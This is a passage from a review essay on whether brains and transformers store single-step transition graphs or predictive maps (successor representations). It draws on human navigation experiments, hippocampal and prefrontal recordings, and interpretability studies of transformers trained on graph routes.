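Fast detours are the best behavioural argument for a graph. In de Cothi and colleagues' maze, people and rats both reached the goal on the first trial of many new layouts, sometimes by a nearly optimal route. They also cite experiments that give weaker support, in which rats needed several exposures before they took the best shortcut and people misjudged directions between places in walled mazes. An animal that sees a gap ahead can also avoid it without recalling a map, and rats in this maze had a wider view of the gaps than people, who navigated through virtual fog.

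People may also take shortcuts without using a graph or an SR. If they know the direction and distance to a goal, they can head straight for it across unfamiliar ground. According to *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* (2025), people adaptively mix this vector-based navigation with strategies based on learned transitions between states.

Asking people to draw the links between states gives more direct evidence that they know single steps. At the end of the experiment in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025), 57 participants connected images of the states they had visited. At least 75% of them correctly drew any given link on the path to the goal, and 30 reconstructed the whole path. They clearly had access to the links, though someone with a good SR might infer them by picking the strongest prediction for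 each state. The drawings also don't show which knowledge guided their earlier choices.

A planner may not use its whole graph, either. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) proposed that people include an obstacle in their plan only if doing so is worth the effort. Their model scores a simplified maze by how well the resulting plan works in the real maze, minus one point for each obstacle included. Each step also subtracts one point, so, roughly, an obstacle is worth including if ignoring it would add more than one step to the journey.

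In the first experiment, 161 people each solved twelve mazes with seven obstacles and reported how aware they had been of each obstacle. The model predicted their answers. It also predicted which obstacles people remembered in later mazes, where some important obstacles lay far from the best route. When the obstacles were hidden, it predicted which ones people uncovered with the mouse. Other people looked at the same patterns or followed the same paths without planning, and their responses did not fully account for these results.

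Ho and colleagues tested the model against ten other predictors, two of them based on the SR. One measured how much an obstacle overlapped with the states that a person would expect to visit if the maze had no obstacles. The other measured the obstacle's distance from bottlenecks, the narrow links between well-connected regions. The simplification model remained a significant predictor on all nine measures, and removing it caused the largest or second-largest loss of fit for each one.

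This is good evidence that people build a small, temporary model for planning. It is weaker evidence about memory, because every maze was new and people could look up its layout without having learned it. Participants had no chance to build an SR of any maze, so the two SR predictors had to use stand-ins. The result also suggests another explanation for failed detours. A person who plans on a graph but leaves out a barrier that seemed unimportant will walk into it, as would someone with an outdated SR.

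### What choices alone can establish

People's choices in the 2017 experiments show that they can't have relied only on stored values, on an SR learned only from their own steps, or on a planner that handles new rewards and new routes equally well. A mixture of predictive map and single steps is the most natural account of the human results as a whole. The case is weaker for rats because it rests mostly on how well one model fits their paths compared with a few others.

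We can infer much less from choices about how the mixture works. A person could use both an SR and a graph when choosing and average the two estimates, or use remembered steps to correct the SR beforehand and then use only the SR. Either method would require a memory of single steps and could produce the same partial adaptation.

Musial and colleagues propose an experiment that could help narrow this down, in which people get more trials with the new routes before the test. A planner that learns routes slowly should then catch up, but an SR agent should not, because practice in the later states doesn't update its row for the starting state. An SR agent that replays might also catch up if the extra trials give it more time to replay, so the experimenter would have to control the rest periods too.

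## What recordings from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex show

Recordings from neurons can settle some questions that a subject's choices leave open, because an experimenter can change a route and see which cells respond. The hippocampus, which mammals need for memory and navigation, contains place cells. Each place cell fires mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. The neighbouring entorhinal cortex contains grid cells, each of which fires at many spots that form a triangular lattice across the floor.

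### Place cells as columns of M

Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017) proposed in *The hippocampus as a predictive map* that place cells encode the SR. Each cell stands for one state s′, and when the animal is in state s the cell fires in proportion to M(s, s′). The activity of all the cells at one moment is then a row of M, and the place field of a single cell is a column.

On a one-way track of five squares with γ = 0.9, the column for the fourth square is (0.729, 0.81, 0.9, 1, 0). Its cell fires from the start of the track, peaks at the fourth square and is silent at the fifth, so its field stretches backwards along the track. In an open room where the animal wanders at random, the column is a round patch that fades with distance, like a conventional place field. Researchers therefore need regular routes or obstacles to test the proposal.

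Rats that run repeatedly in one direction along a track have place fields that skew backwards. Simpler accounts based on straight-line distance or path length don't easily explain this, because neither measure depends on which way the animal usually runs. But the skew doesn't prove that the brain stores M, since the recurrent network of Fang and colleagues, which stores only T, would have skewed fields too.

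George, de Cothi and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid learning of predictive maps with STDP and theta phase precession*, showed in simulation that a simple learning rule and the timing of place-cell firing can produce the skew. Under this rule, a connection between two cells strengthens if the first fires just before the second and weakens if the order is reversed. Place cells also fire in sweeps, about ten a second, that run from places just behind the animal to places just ahead. The sweeps compress seconds of running into the milliseconds over which the rule works. After 30 simulated minutes on a circular track, the connections closely matched an SR learned by temporal differences (R² = 0.87). Without the sweeps, the connections lost their bias towards the direction of travel. The brain could therefore learn an approximate SR without computing prediction errors. But the rule might also produce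 skewed fields that the brain doesn't use to evaluate anything.

Place fields' responses to barriers are weaker evidence for the successor representation (SR). An SR place field stops at a wall because an animal on one side will not soon be on the other, but a field that depends on path length would stop there too. The timing is also a problem, because place cells respond to a new barrier almost at once, while an SR over fixed locations changes only as the animal walks the new routes.

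In *Neurobiological successor features for spatial navigation*, de Cothi and Barry (2020) built a successor representation (SR) from simulated boundary vector cells, neurons that fire when a wall lies at a certain distance and direction. When they put a barrier into the simulated room, 32 of the model's 160 place cells immediately gained a second field on the other side of it, before the SR matrix changed. Seven of the 32 lost one of their two fields as the agent explored further. The immediate change came from sensing the barrier, and the later one came from learning new routes. Moving a wall in a real experiment causes both kinds of change.

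The proposal also applies to states that are not places. In an earlier experiment, people watched abstract images in an order set by a random walk on a graph with several tightly connected clusters. Hippocampal activity was more similar for images from the same cluster. This would be expected if the hippocampus encodes rows of M, since images in a cluster have similar successors. But a brain that stored only one-step transitions could produce the same result, since T and M share a spectral embedding.

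When rats swam around a ring-shaped pool to a hidden platform, the platform's segment contained the most place fields, and the segment just before it contained the second most. The successor representation (SR) accounts for this crowding, but at least one of its predictions failed. It implies that fields near the platform should also be larger, and the recordings did not show that.

Stachenfeld and colleagues proposed that each grid cell encodes an eigenvector of M. This explains why the grid lattice breaks into repeating pieces in a maze of parallel corridors and why it distorts in a trapezoid-shaped room. These effects aren't evidence for M over T, because the two matrices have the same eigenvectors. The simulated patterns also match real grid cells only loosely. De Cothi and Barry scored how hexagonal the patterns were, and the average was below zero for both the standard SR (−0.27) and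 their own version (−0.28). Other modellers have obtained more hexagonal patterns by requiring firing rates to be non-negative, so this problem may be fixable.

### Two maps in the human hippocampus

In most experiments, places that are close together also tend to follow one another, which makes it hard to tell a predictive map from a map of distances. Garvert, Saanum and colleagues (2023), in *Hippocampal spatio-predictive cognitive maps adaptively guide reward generalization*, separated the two by letting 48 people freely explore a virtual arena containing 12 monsters, each visible only from nearby. Two people could therefore learn the same layout but meet the monsters in quite different orders. Later, in a brain scanner, they chose which of two monsters was worth more, where a monster's value depended only on its location.

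The researchers computed a successor representation from each participant's route and used it to predict how that participant would generalise from one monster's value to another's. A mixture of predictive and straight-line distances was the best model for an estimated 68% of participants. Straight-line distances alone were best for 23%, and predictive distances alone for 8%.

The brain scans gave clearer evidence for the spatial map. Garvert and colleagues measured how the response to each monster depended on the monster shown just before it, a common way to estimate how similarly the brain represents two things. Across the group, responses in the right hippocampus varied with straight-line distance, but no such effect for predictive distance survived statistical correction. The predictive map appeared only in differences between people, with those whose choices relied more on it also showing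 a stronger predictive signal in the hippocampus (r = 0.40).

As the task went on, participants relied more on the spatial map, which was the useful one, and the predictive signal weakened. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, reflected which of the two maps had better predicted each reward. Garvert and colleagues conclude that this region drives the change in the hippocampus, though scans alone cannot show which region influences the other.

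Neither of these maps is a transition graph of the arena. The spatial map consists of straight-line distances, which people could have worked out without storing any connections. To get the predictive distances, the researchers converted each SR into the probabilities of meeting one monster directly after another. Someone who remembered only those one-step probabilities would have the same predictive distances. The experiment therefore shows that the order of experience matters, but not whether the hippocampus stores that order as T or as M.

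### Longer predictions in the subiculum

The place cells in most of these studies are in CA1, a part of the hippocampus that receives input from another part, CA3. Kuniyoshi and Yamazaki (2026), in *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs*, cite recordings in which the skew was prominent in CA1 and largely absent in CA3. They built their model to match, with a layer of ordinary place cells feeding a predictive layer.

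Cells in the subiculum, the main output of the hippocampus, fit the SR better than cells in CA1 do. In *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping*, Bennett, de Cothi and colleagues (2026) trained an SR on the recorded paths of rats and mice, using simulated place cells as inputs. Because rodents tend to run along walls and linger in corners, the SR cells developed fields that stretched along walls and into corners when the predictive horizon was long, as many fields in the subiculum do. When the same criterion was applied to all three groups, 41% of the recorded subicular cells responded to boundaries, compared with 36% of the SR cells and 24% of the simulated place cells.

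The rival explanation is that these are boundary vector cells. The usual version of that model spreads the cells' preferred distances and directions evenly, but the recorded cells' preferences clustered at short distances from the walls and at right angles to them, as those of the SR cells did. This counts against the even spread, though a modeller could drop that assumption and still hold that the cells detect walls. The habit of running along walls would then not explain the clustering.

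In their 2025 preprint, Bennett and colleagues reported in full a broader comparison that examined how similar firing patterns were in different parts of a square arena.

| Model | Correlation with subiculum | Correlation with CA1 |
|---|---|---|
| SR trained on real paths | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| SR trained on random walks | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Simulated place cells | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The SR trained on real paths was significantly better than the other two in the subiculum, but not significantly different from either in CA1. The best discount factor, γ, also differed between the regions. An SR looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, and the model took about ten steps per second. The best fits for CA1 cells had γ between 0.9 and 0.95, a horizon of one to two seconds, while those for subicular cells had γ around 0.995, a horizon of up to 20 seconds.

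At a horizon of one second, a successor representation (SR) field looks much like the place field it started from, so the two are hard to distinguish in CA1 recordings from open arenas. The better evidence for a long-run predictive map now comes from the subiculum, which the original proposal was not about. Even there, Bennett and colleagues did not test a recurrent network that stores the transition matrix T, although the subiculum has many feedback connections.

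### Locked doors and moving barriers

Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity in a complex space*, changed the routes through a maze without changing how it looked. Five rats moved between four identical boxes by pushing through saloon-type doors, which the experimenters could lock in one or both directions. A locked door felt no different until a rat pushed it. The rats soon pushed less on the locked sides and still avoided them somewhat after the experimenters had unlocked every door, so they must have remembered which ways had been closed.

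Their CA1 place cells did not reflect this. Firing maps from before and after doors were locked were as similar as maps from two sessions with all the doors open, even within 25 cm of a locked door. When one door was locked both ways, only 13 of 261 cells changed in a pattern that could reflect the new connections, no more than between identical sessions. The researchers used only the periods when the rats were foraging inside a box, because rats on their way to a goal behave differently when a door is locked.

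This is a problem for the idea that CA1 fields are columns of a long-horizon SR, because such fields should change near a blocked doorway. It is less of a problem if the horizon is short. The rats got a new goal only about once every two minutes and mostly foraged in between. If CA1 predicts one or two seconds ahead, its predictions during foraging hardly include the next box, so locking the door changes them very little. Duvelle and colleagues suggest that SR effects may need more repetitive behaviour than their task involved.

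Other recordings are less clear-cut. *Generative emergence of non-local representations in the hippocampus* (2025) reports that a new detour caused strong changes in place cells, though a detour also changes where the animal runs. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* (2025) reports that cells in a four-room maze developed new place fields at a recently locked door after they had fired in replay. A few cells may therefore register a locked door even if the population as a whole barely changes.

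If place cells mostly keep firing at the same locations, the routes could be stored in the connections between them. The place cells would then be the nodes of a graph and the connections its edges. One way to look for those edges is to record replay. During replay, the animal stands still while its place cells fire in a rapid sequence that traces a path through the maze.

Widloski and Foster (2022), in *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers*, studied hippocampal replay in rats in a square arena with nine food wells. Before every session they put six see-through barriers into some of 12 slots, which allows 924 arrangements, and chose a new "home" well that gave chocolate on every second trial. Some rats completed more than 90 sessions. They recorded up to 295 place cells at once and scored how well each session's replays ran alongside barriers instead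 of through them. In 27 of 31 sessions, the replays fitted the actual arrangement better than at least 95% of the other possible arrangements. The replays adapted early in the session, often led to the home well and tended to match where the rat went next.

Most place fields did not move, with a cell's firing map remaining stable in 58% of comparisons between neighbouring sessions. The timing of activity among the stable cells alone still reflected the barriers. Many of the unstable cells seemed to respond to nearby barriers, because their old fields came back when a barrier returned to its earlier position.

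Stable nodes with changing edges are what one would expect from a transition graph. The replays are harder to explain with an SR, because a row of M doesn't give the order of future visits. An animal could find a path by always moving to the neighbouring place with the highest prediction for the home well, but it would need to know which places are neighbours. The hippocampus, or something that drives it, must therefore have access to single-step transitions.

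The result does not show that these steps form a full graph of labelled actions. The rats had walked through each new arrangement before most of the replays, and connections that only record recent steps, a version of T, would also steer replay around the barriers. Replay through a new gap that the rat had seen but not yet used would be stronger evidence. The recordings also do not show where the steps are stored. *A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze* addresses a weakness of older models, which connected place cells according to straight-line distance and so linked cells on opposite sides of a thin wall. Learned connections within the hippocampus would solve this, but Widloski and Foster also consider that other brain regions might store the layout and steer the replay.

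### How a brain could learn a graph

A graph is useful only if its nodes are right, and choosing them is hard when two places look the same. Suppose a rat runs either A–X–B or C–X–D, where X stands for two middle sections that look identical. With one node for X, a graph can't predict whether B or D comes next. The clone-structured graph, a model from machine learning, gives each observation several possible hidden states, called clones. It starts with random connections between clones. It then uses the whole sequence to estimate which clone was active at each moment, recounts the transitions between clones, and repeats these two steps until its predictions stop improving. One clone of X ends up between A and B, and another between C and D. The result is a transition graph with edges labelled by action, which the model can search for routes.

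In 2025, Weinan Sun and colleagues published recordings that closely resemble this process. They followed thousands of CA1 neurons for weeks as mice learned two slightly different versions of a virtual track. At first, activity was similar wherever the tracks looked similar. With training, these similar patterns became almost unrelated to each other, or orthogonal, so that each stage of each track had its own pattern, like the states in a state machine. Of the models they compared, only the clone-structured graph reproduced both the final patterns and the order in which they developed.

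This is good evidence that the hippocampus learns hidden states, but much weaker evidence about how it stores the links between them. Once the two clones of X exist, an agent can learn an SR over them just as easily as a graph. The SR's rows for the two clones would also differ, because one leads to B and the other to D. Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues, in *The hippocampus as a generative model* (2026), point out that the SR does not explain how an animal infers hidden states. A clone model could fill that gap in the theory without replacing the SR.

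The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, another model, learns structure that carries over between environments. For example, in any open room, taking one step each north, east, south and west returns an animal to where it started. The model is a neural network that keeps a code for the current position and updates it with a separate set of learned weights for each action. A fast memory, which represents the hippocampus, links each position to what the animal sees there. After training in many rooms, the network has learned how positions connect in rooms of that kind, so in a new one it only has to learn what is at each position. It can then predict what the animal will see after a shortcut it has never taken.

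The position code develops cells that resemble grid cells, so both a model that stores the effects of single actions and one that stores long-run predictions, such as the successor representation (SR), can account for grid cells. Unlike the SR's predictions, the action weights don't depend on the animal's habits. General rules don't cover exceptions such as a door that is locked today, so the animal has to store those somewhere else.

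### Planning in prefrontal cortex

To plan with a graph, a brain has to search it as well as store it. Damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, impairs many kinds of planning, and Kristopher Jensen and colleagues have proposed how its circuits could do the search. In their model, separate groups of neurons represent the present, one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, and every group has a neuron for each location. A neuron for one location excites the neurons in the next group for the locations the animal can reach from there. The connections between each pair of neighbouring groups therefore contain a copy of the transition graph.

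In the two chains with an added choice at state 0, the groups would cover state 0 now, states 1 and 2 after one step, 3 and 4 after two, and 5 and 6 after three. If the large reward is at state 6, it excites the neuron for "state 6 in three steps". That neuron supports "state 4 in two steps", which supports "state 2 in one step". Activity for the path through state 1 gets less support and fades, so the animal goes to state 2. When Jensen and colleagues trained ordinary recurrent networks on planning tasks, the networks developed much the same arrangement.

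This theory predicts that, during planning, cells separately represent where the animal will be in two steps and in three. Finding such cells could distinguish the two forms, because a row of M adds all future times together. Researchers have already found prefrontal cells that represent separate steps, but in tasks where the animal holds a sequence in memory, which it can do without a map. Duvelle and colleagues also cite human studies in which prefrontal activity varied with the number of connections available, which is some evidence that this region is sensitive to routes.

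### A division of labour

These findings would fit together if different regions held different parts of the world model. CA1 would represent the current state and replay short sequences of steps, while the subiculum would add predictions over many seconds. The entorhinal cortex would supply general structure, and the prefrontal cortex would search for a route. Stachenfeld and colleagues suggested a similar combination within a single plan, in which the animal simulates a few steps ahead and then uses the SR to estimate the value of everything beyond them. The simulation would account for a nearby door that had been closed, and the SR would save the animal from simulating the rest of the journey.

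No one has yet recorded all these regions while changing one route and holding behaviour constant, so the division remains a hypothesis. The newest work adds to it but doesn't settle it. *Sleep strengthens successor representations of learned sequences in humans* (2026) ties long-run predictions to sleep, when the brain replays experience. But sleep could also strengthen single links, and a chain of stronger links would produce stronger long-run predictions. *Boundary Vector Cells Encode a Future‐Biased Spectrum of Positions in the Rat* (2026) extends earlier findings that CA1 firing best matches the rat's position about 120 milliseconds later. A lead that short doesn't require a learned map, since speed and heading are enough to predict where the animal will be. PsyPost's *Hippocampal neurons shift their activity backward in time to anticipate rewards* (2026) describes a change that an agent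 that stores only values would also show, because its reward predictions spread back to earlier states as it learns.

Experiments that interfere with one region while recording another would be more informative. In *A frontal cortical world model shapes inference of causal relationships in hippocampus*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the frontal cortex influences the hippocampus. Replay is a good place to look for such an influence. Many replays coincide with ripples, which are brief bursts of fast electrical activity. In *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, Widloski and Foster (2025) found that the parts of the arena where replay came with ripples shifted when the barriers moved. Nalluru and colleagues predict that silencing the medial entorhinal cortex during ripples would stop hippocampal sequences from following their usual structure. If replays in a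 barrier maze then began to run through the walls, at least some of the edges would have to depend on cells outside the hippocampus.

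## How transformers store graphs they were trained on

Researchers can look directly for edges in a small transformer because they know the graph that produced the training data and can inspect every weight. This lets them check whether the network stores single steps, a longer-range map or both.

### Separate tables for edges and routes

In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to find routes through directed graphs, whose edges run one way only. Each training example lists a source, a target and a full route, so a route from C to D through B is written "C D C B D". In the test, the model receives a new source and target and has to write the route.

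At each point, the model needs to know only where it is and where it is going. A good next node is one that an edge leads to and from which the target is still within reach. Wang and colleagues proved that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can follow this rule on any graph, as long as its vectors are large enough. They then analysed what training would put into such a network. In their simplified version, the score for moving to node k is

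score(k) = W^M(current, k) + W^V(target, k).

A node's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. W^M is a table of edges with a row for each current node, and W^V is a table of routes with a row for each target.

Training raises the entry W^V(t, k) if k came next on training routes to t more often than the model predicted, and lowers it if k came next less often. The predicted count is the sum of the probabilities the model gave to k on those routes. If k never comes next on a route to t, the entry can only fall. The edge table changes in the same way, with the current node in place of the target. After training, the edge table has high entries for the edges on the training routes, and the route table has high entries for the nodes that came after the source on routes to each target.

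Suppose a graph has four nodes and the edges A→B, C→B and B→D. The training routes are A→B, B→D and C→B→D, so the model has never seen a route from A to D. For simplicity, every pair that occurred in training has a score of 5 and every other pair has a score of 0. The table shows the scores at A when the target is D.

| Next node | Edge table | Route table, C→B→D seen whole | Total | Route table, C→B→D seen in pieces | Total |
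|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A or C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the training data includes C→B→D, the model moves from A to B with a probability of 99%. It learned from this route that B lies on the way to D, and its edge table contains the edge from A to B, so it can produce a route that was not in the training data. If the shorter route C→B replaces C→B→D, the training data still contains every edge, but B never comes next on a route to D. B and D then tie, and about half the time the model jumps straight from A to D along an edge that doesn't exist. Another exit from A that led to a dead end would also score 5.

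More training on the same routes won't help. In those routes, the only step with D as its target starts at B, and the correct next node is D. Training penalizes any probability the model gives to B as the next node, so it lowers W^V(D, B) even though B is on the way to D. The training loss is lowest when the model's predictions match how often each next node followed in its data, and the model would have to depart from those frequencies to join separate pieces.

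Wang and colleagues found much the same in ordinary transformers with up to six layers and six heads, which they trained on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes. In the one-layer models that found routes well, attention was almost entirely on the target. On 100-node graphs, the large entries in the edge table matched the real edges. The table was less exact on larger graphs because the models' vectors had only 120 dimensions. If a node could reach a target but never appeared on a training route to it, its entry in the route table was about as low as that of a node that couldn't reach the target. Even with six layers, the models were usually much less accurate on routes they had to join from separate pieces.

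The edge table is close to a transition graph. It lacks action labels but doesn't need them, because the only action is to name the next node. The route table is more like a predictive map, since it links nodes to targets several steps away. Its row for a target resembles that target's column in the successor representation (SR), with a rough yes or no in place of discounted visits. However, temporal-difference learning lets an SR join pieces of routes, because a step from A to B copies B's predictions into A's row. The route table's training does no such copying.

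This study separates the two forms, at least in one-layer models. The two tables sit in different parts of the network, and gaps in the route table predict which routes the model gets wrong. Raising W^V(D, B) by hand should make the model start finding the route from A to D, and confirming this would strengthen the case.

A follow-up, *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025), tries to close the gap by training the model to predict several future nodes at once and adding a layer that links the predictions for successive steps. Both changes should help the model learn that if A leads to B and B leads to D, then A leads to D.

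The edge table can't be much simpler, because it needs a separate entry for each pair of nodes. *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (2026) proves this for networks that have to detect impossible steps. In the two chains from earlier, 3→5 and 4→6 are edges, while 3→6 and 4→5 are not. Suppose a network gives each node one score as a starting point and another as an end point, and rates each step by adding the start node's first score to the end node's second. The two real edges then have the same combined total as the two impossible ones, because the same four numbers go into both. No cut-off can therefore separate the real edges from the impossible ones.

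If the task has no target, a transformer may learn only single steps. Shi and Cao (2025), in *Towards Understanding Transformers in Learning Random Walks*, studied a one-layer transformer that predicts the next position of a walker on a circle, which moves clockwise with a fixed probability and otherwise anticlockwise. They proved that attention converges on the latest position and that the matrix applied to it converges, up to scale, to the one-step matrix T. The SR of this walk would have a positive entry for every pair of nodes, so the network has stored T and not M. This isn't surprising, since the task only requires one-step probabilities, but it shows that a network can learn single steps perfectly without storing a long-range map.

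### Coordinates for edges

In those experiments, the graph stays the same throughout training, and the weights come to store it. Cohen and colleagues instead put a new graph in each prompt as a list of edges and trained transformers to output the shortest path between two of its nodes. The weights therefore store a method for representing graphs, and the model has to build its map of each graph as it processes the prompt.

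The graphs had 3 to 10 nodes, and none of the test graphs were in the training set. The researchers shuffled the edges and relabelled the nodes at random so the models couldn't rely on names. One-layer models failed, but two-layer models found a shortest path 99.42% of the time. They failed mostly on graphs with many routes only slightly longer than the shortest.

After the first layer, the model has a vector for each edge in the list. The distances between these vectors closely matched distances in a spectral embedding of the line graph, and the correlation was 0.92 in the model with four attention heads. The line graph has a node for each edge of the original graph and connects two nodes if their edges share an endpoint. In the second layer, some heads attend to the edges that touch the current node and others to the edges that touch the target.

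Cohen and colleagues turned these observations into a hand-written algorithm, Spectral Line Navigation. It compares every edge at the current node with every edge at the target, finds the closest pair in the spectral embedding, and moves along that pair's edge at the current node. In a corridor A–B–C–D, the line graph is a chain of three nodes, AB–BC–CD, and its main coordinate is 1 for AB, 0 for BC and −1 for CD. To get from B to D, the algorithm compares the edges at B with CD, the only edge at D. AB is 2 away from CD and BC is 1 away, so it moves along BC to C. At C, one of the available edges is CD, at a distance of 0, so the algorithm moves along it to D.

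The hand-written algorithm found a shortest path in 99.32% of test cases, almost as often as the transformer. One coordinate was enough for about 80% of the graphs, and the researchers used more for the rest. The 99.32% figure therefore partly depends on choosing the right number of coordinates for each graph.

Standard shortest-path algorithms use dynamic programming, which builds up distances one step at a time. Cohen and colleagues found no sign of this in their models, whose two layers would leave little room for it on a path of ten nodes. The models also learned paths of three, four and more nodes at the same time, whereas a step-by-step method might be expected to learn shorter paths first. Deeper networks may work differently, since a six-layer transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues trained on tree-shaped graphs repeated a similar operation from layer to layer.

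Ten nodes can have up to 45 edges, so under the spectral account, a model should also need vectors with more than 45 dimensions to keep all the edges distinct. Models with 64 dimensions learned the task, while models with 32 learned it only when the graphs had 25 edges or fewer. These results fit the prediction, but any method that gives each edge its own direction would need about as many dimensions.

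Because T and M share their eigenvectors, the study does not separate the two forms. If the model works like the hand-written algorithm, it uses something of each, taking the single steps from the prompt and using the coordinates to choose the one that leads towards the target. The evidence that the model uses the coordinates is indirect, since it rests on correlations and on the success of a similar algorithm. A direct test would be to move one edge's vector and check whether the path changes.

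### Lookup and geometry in memorised graphs

Transformers can also develop coordinates for a single graph that they memorise in their weights. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two ways of storing such a graph. In a lookup memory, each node has an arbitrary vector, and a matrix W records which nodes are connected, so the score for v after u is Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v), where Φ(u) is the vector for u. In a geometric memory, the score is Φ(u)·Φ(v). The vectors' positions encode the edges, and two nodes can end up close together even though they never appeared side by side in training.

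Their main test uses a path-star graph, in which many separate arms of equal length extend from a central node. Given the node at the tip of one arm, the model has to write the path from the centre to that tip. The first step is the hardest, because a random guess among 10,000 arms is right once in 10,000 tries. The researchers trained the model on every individual edge, in both directions, and on complete paths for 75% of the arms. On the other arms, it chose the first node with up to 100% accuracy, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. This worked even when they trained it only on the first step of each path.

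A model with a lookup memory would have to trace the arm backwards through several single steps before writing anything, with no feedback on the steps in between. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the node vectors, which leaves only lookup, the models failed. A geometric memory makes the problem much easier because all the nodes of an arm can sit close together, so the model only has to pick whichever first node is nearest to the tip. The trained vectors showed this pattern, though less strongly when the model had been trained only on single edges.

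These models joined pieces of a graph that had only appeared separately in their training data, which the models in *ALPINE* could not do. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect this is because the *ALPINE* models were trained only on paths, not on individual edges. For the large graphs, training on edges in both directions was essential. The simplified model in *ALPINE* also gives each node a fixed vector, so it cannot form a geometry.

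Storing the graph in the weights also matters. When each prompt contains a new path-star graph, models trained to predict one node at a time do no better than chance on the first step. They learn to copy the next node along the arm they are already on, which works everywhere except at the centre, where they must choose an arm. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that predicting several nodes at once overcomes this problem as the training data grows.

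It is unclear why training produces the geometry rather than a lookup table. A small network on a small graph can learn a lookup table in two training steps, while the geometry takes 100 or more. For sparse graphs, the geometry isn't much more compact than the table. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the geometry's shape to the graph's leading eigenvectors, but they leave open why it forms instead of a lookup table.

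A lookup memory is a transition graph, while a geometric memory can be a predictive map or a transition graph, depending on how its vectors weight the eigenvectors. If the vectors mainly use the coarse eigenvectors, their products reflect closeness over many steps, as the SR of a random walk does. If they use all the eigenvectors in the right proportions, their products reproduce the original edges exactly, and the network has stored a transition graph in different coordinates.

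Some of the trained networks placed neighbouring nodes far apart and nodes two steps apart close together. This alternating pattern, also seen in the three-square corridor, is strong in T but weak in M. When it is strong in a network, it therefore suggests that the network stores single steps. Its absence is harder to interpret, because some architectures cannot produce it.

### Memorised chains without distances

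In *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026) also trained transformers to memorise graphs but often found no geometry. Their main models had eight layers and learned graphs of 60 nodes. Given a node, the model had to output a node it has an edge to, and its accuracy was at least 99.9% on every graph.

The researchers then compared the shortest-path distance between each pair of nodes with the distance between their final-layer vectors. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two distances put all pairs in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. In the main experiment, the chain, the cycle and a random graph with three edges per node had one-way edges. The small-world graph had two-way edges in every experiment. To build it, the researchers joined each node in a ring to the two nearest nodes on either side, then moved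 a fifth of the edges to random places. The table also shows the results when every graph had two-way edges, and when the model trained on walks of eight nodes.

| Graph | Main experiment | All edges two-way | Eight-node walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Cycle | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Three edges per node | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Small world | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

Reddy and colleagues attribute the differences to symmetry. If the task treats nodes as interchangeable, the model can give them arbitrary vectors, and irregular connections limit this freedom. But symmetry can't be the main reason, because the small-world ring is completely symmetric before any edges are moved, yet it had a correlation of 0.56. There was also almost no correlation for the one-way chain, which has no symmetry.

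Shared neighbours seem a better explanation. In the unmodified ring, adjacent nodes have two of their four neighbours in common, while nodes five or more places apart have none. The model has to make similar predictions for nearby nodes, so it helps to give them similar vectors. In a one-way chain, no two nodes share a successor. The results across architectures fit this explanation, because even a model with only node vectors and one linear layer had a correlation of 0.55 on the small-world graph.

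These results seem to contradict those of Noroozizadeh and colleagues, whose transformer memorised a cycle of 15 nodes and gave it a clear geometry, with the similarity between node vectors falling gradually from each node to the one opposite. The size of the graph doesn't explain the difference, since Reddy and colleagues also found no correlation on a one-way cycle of 16 nodes. In their main models, the correlations for the chain and cycle were close to zero at every layer, including the input vectors.

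Part of the difference comes from the measure. On a one-way cycle of 60 nodes, it takes one step to get from node 1 to node 2 and 59 steps to get back, but the distance between their vectors is the same both ways, so even a perfect circle of vectors could not score close to 1. Two-way edges remove this problem, but adjacent nodes on a two-way cycle have no neighbours in common, whereas nodes two steps apart share one. That favours the zigzag pattern, which a rank correlation would largely miss. Noroozizadeh and colleagues looked for such patterns by comparing the vectors with the graph's eigenvectors.

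Training settings also affect whether a network forms a useful geometry. In one of the small networks that Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained on the 15-node cycle, large random starting vectors and a low learning rate produced a pure lookup memory. Raising the learning rate restored some of the geometry. Both studies therefore found networks that had memorised cycles perfectly without forming any useful geometry.

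The results conflict only if the earlier study is read as claiming that memorising a graph always produces a map of its distances. It is still unclear how common such maps are. The path-star experiments show that a network can form and use one, even for a very large graph, but the experiments on chains and cycles show that accurate recall is not evidence of a map. Taking both sets of measurements on the same networks would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the measure and how much from training.

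Reddy and colleagues did not design their study to separate a transition graph from a predictive map, and the small-world result fits both, because nodes with shared neighbours have similar rows in both T and M. The one-way chain is more informative. Almost any two rows of its T are equally far apart, since each contains a single 1 in a different column, whereas rows of M overlap less as the distance between their nodes grows. With γ = 0.9 and away from the end of the chain, the distance between rows of M is about 1.0 for nodes one step apart and 2.6 for nodes ten steps apart. If the vectors had resembled the rows of a long-range SR, the correlation would have been well above 0.04. They look much more like a list of single steps, though the network could still have kept a long-range map in a few directions that contribute little to the overall distances.

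## The transformer trained on Manhattan taxi routes

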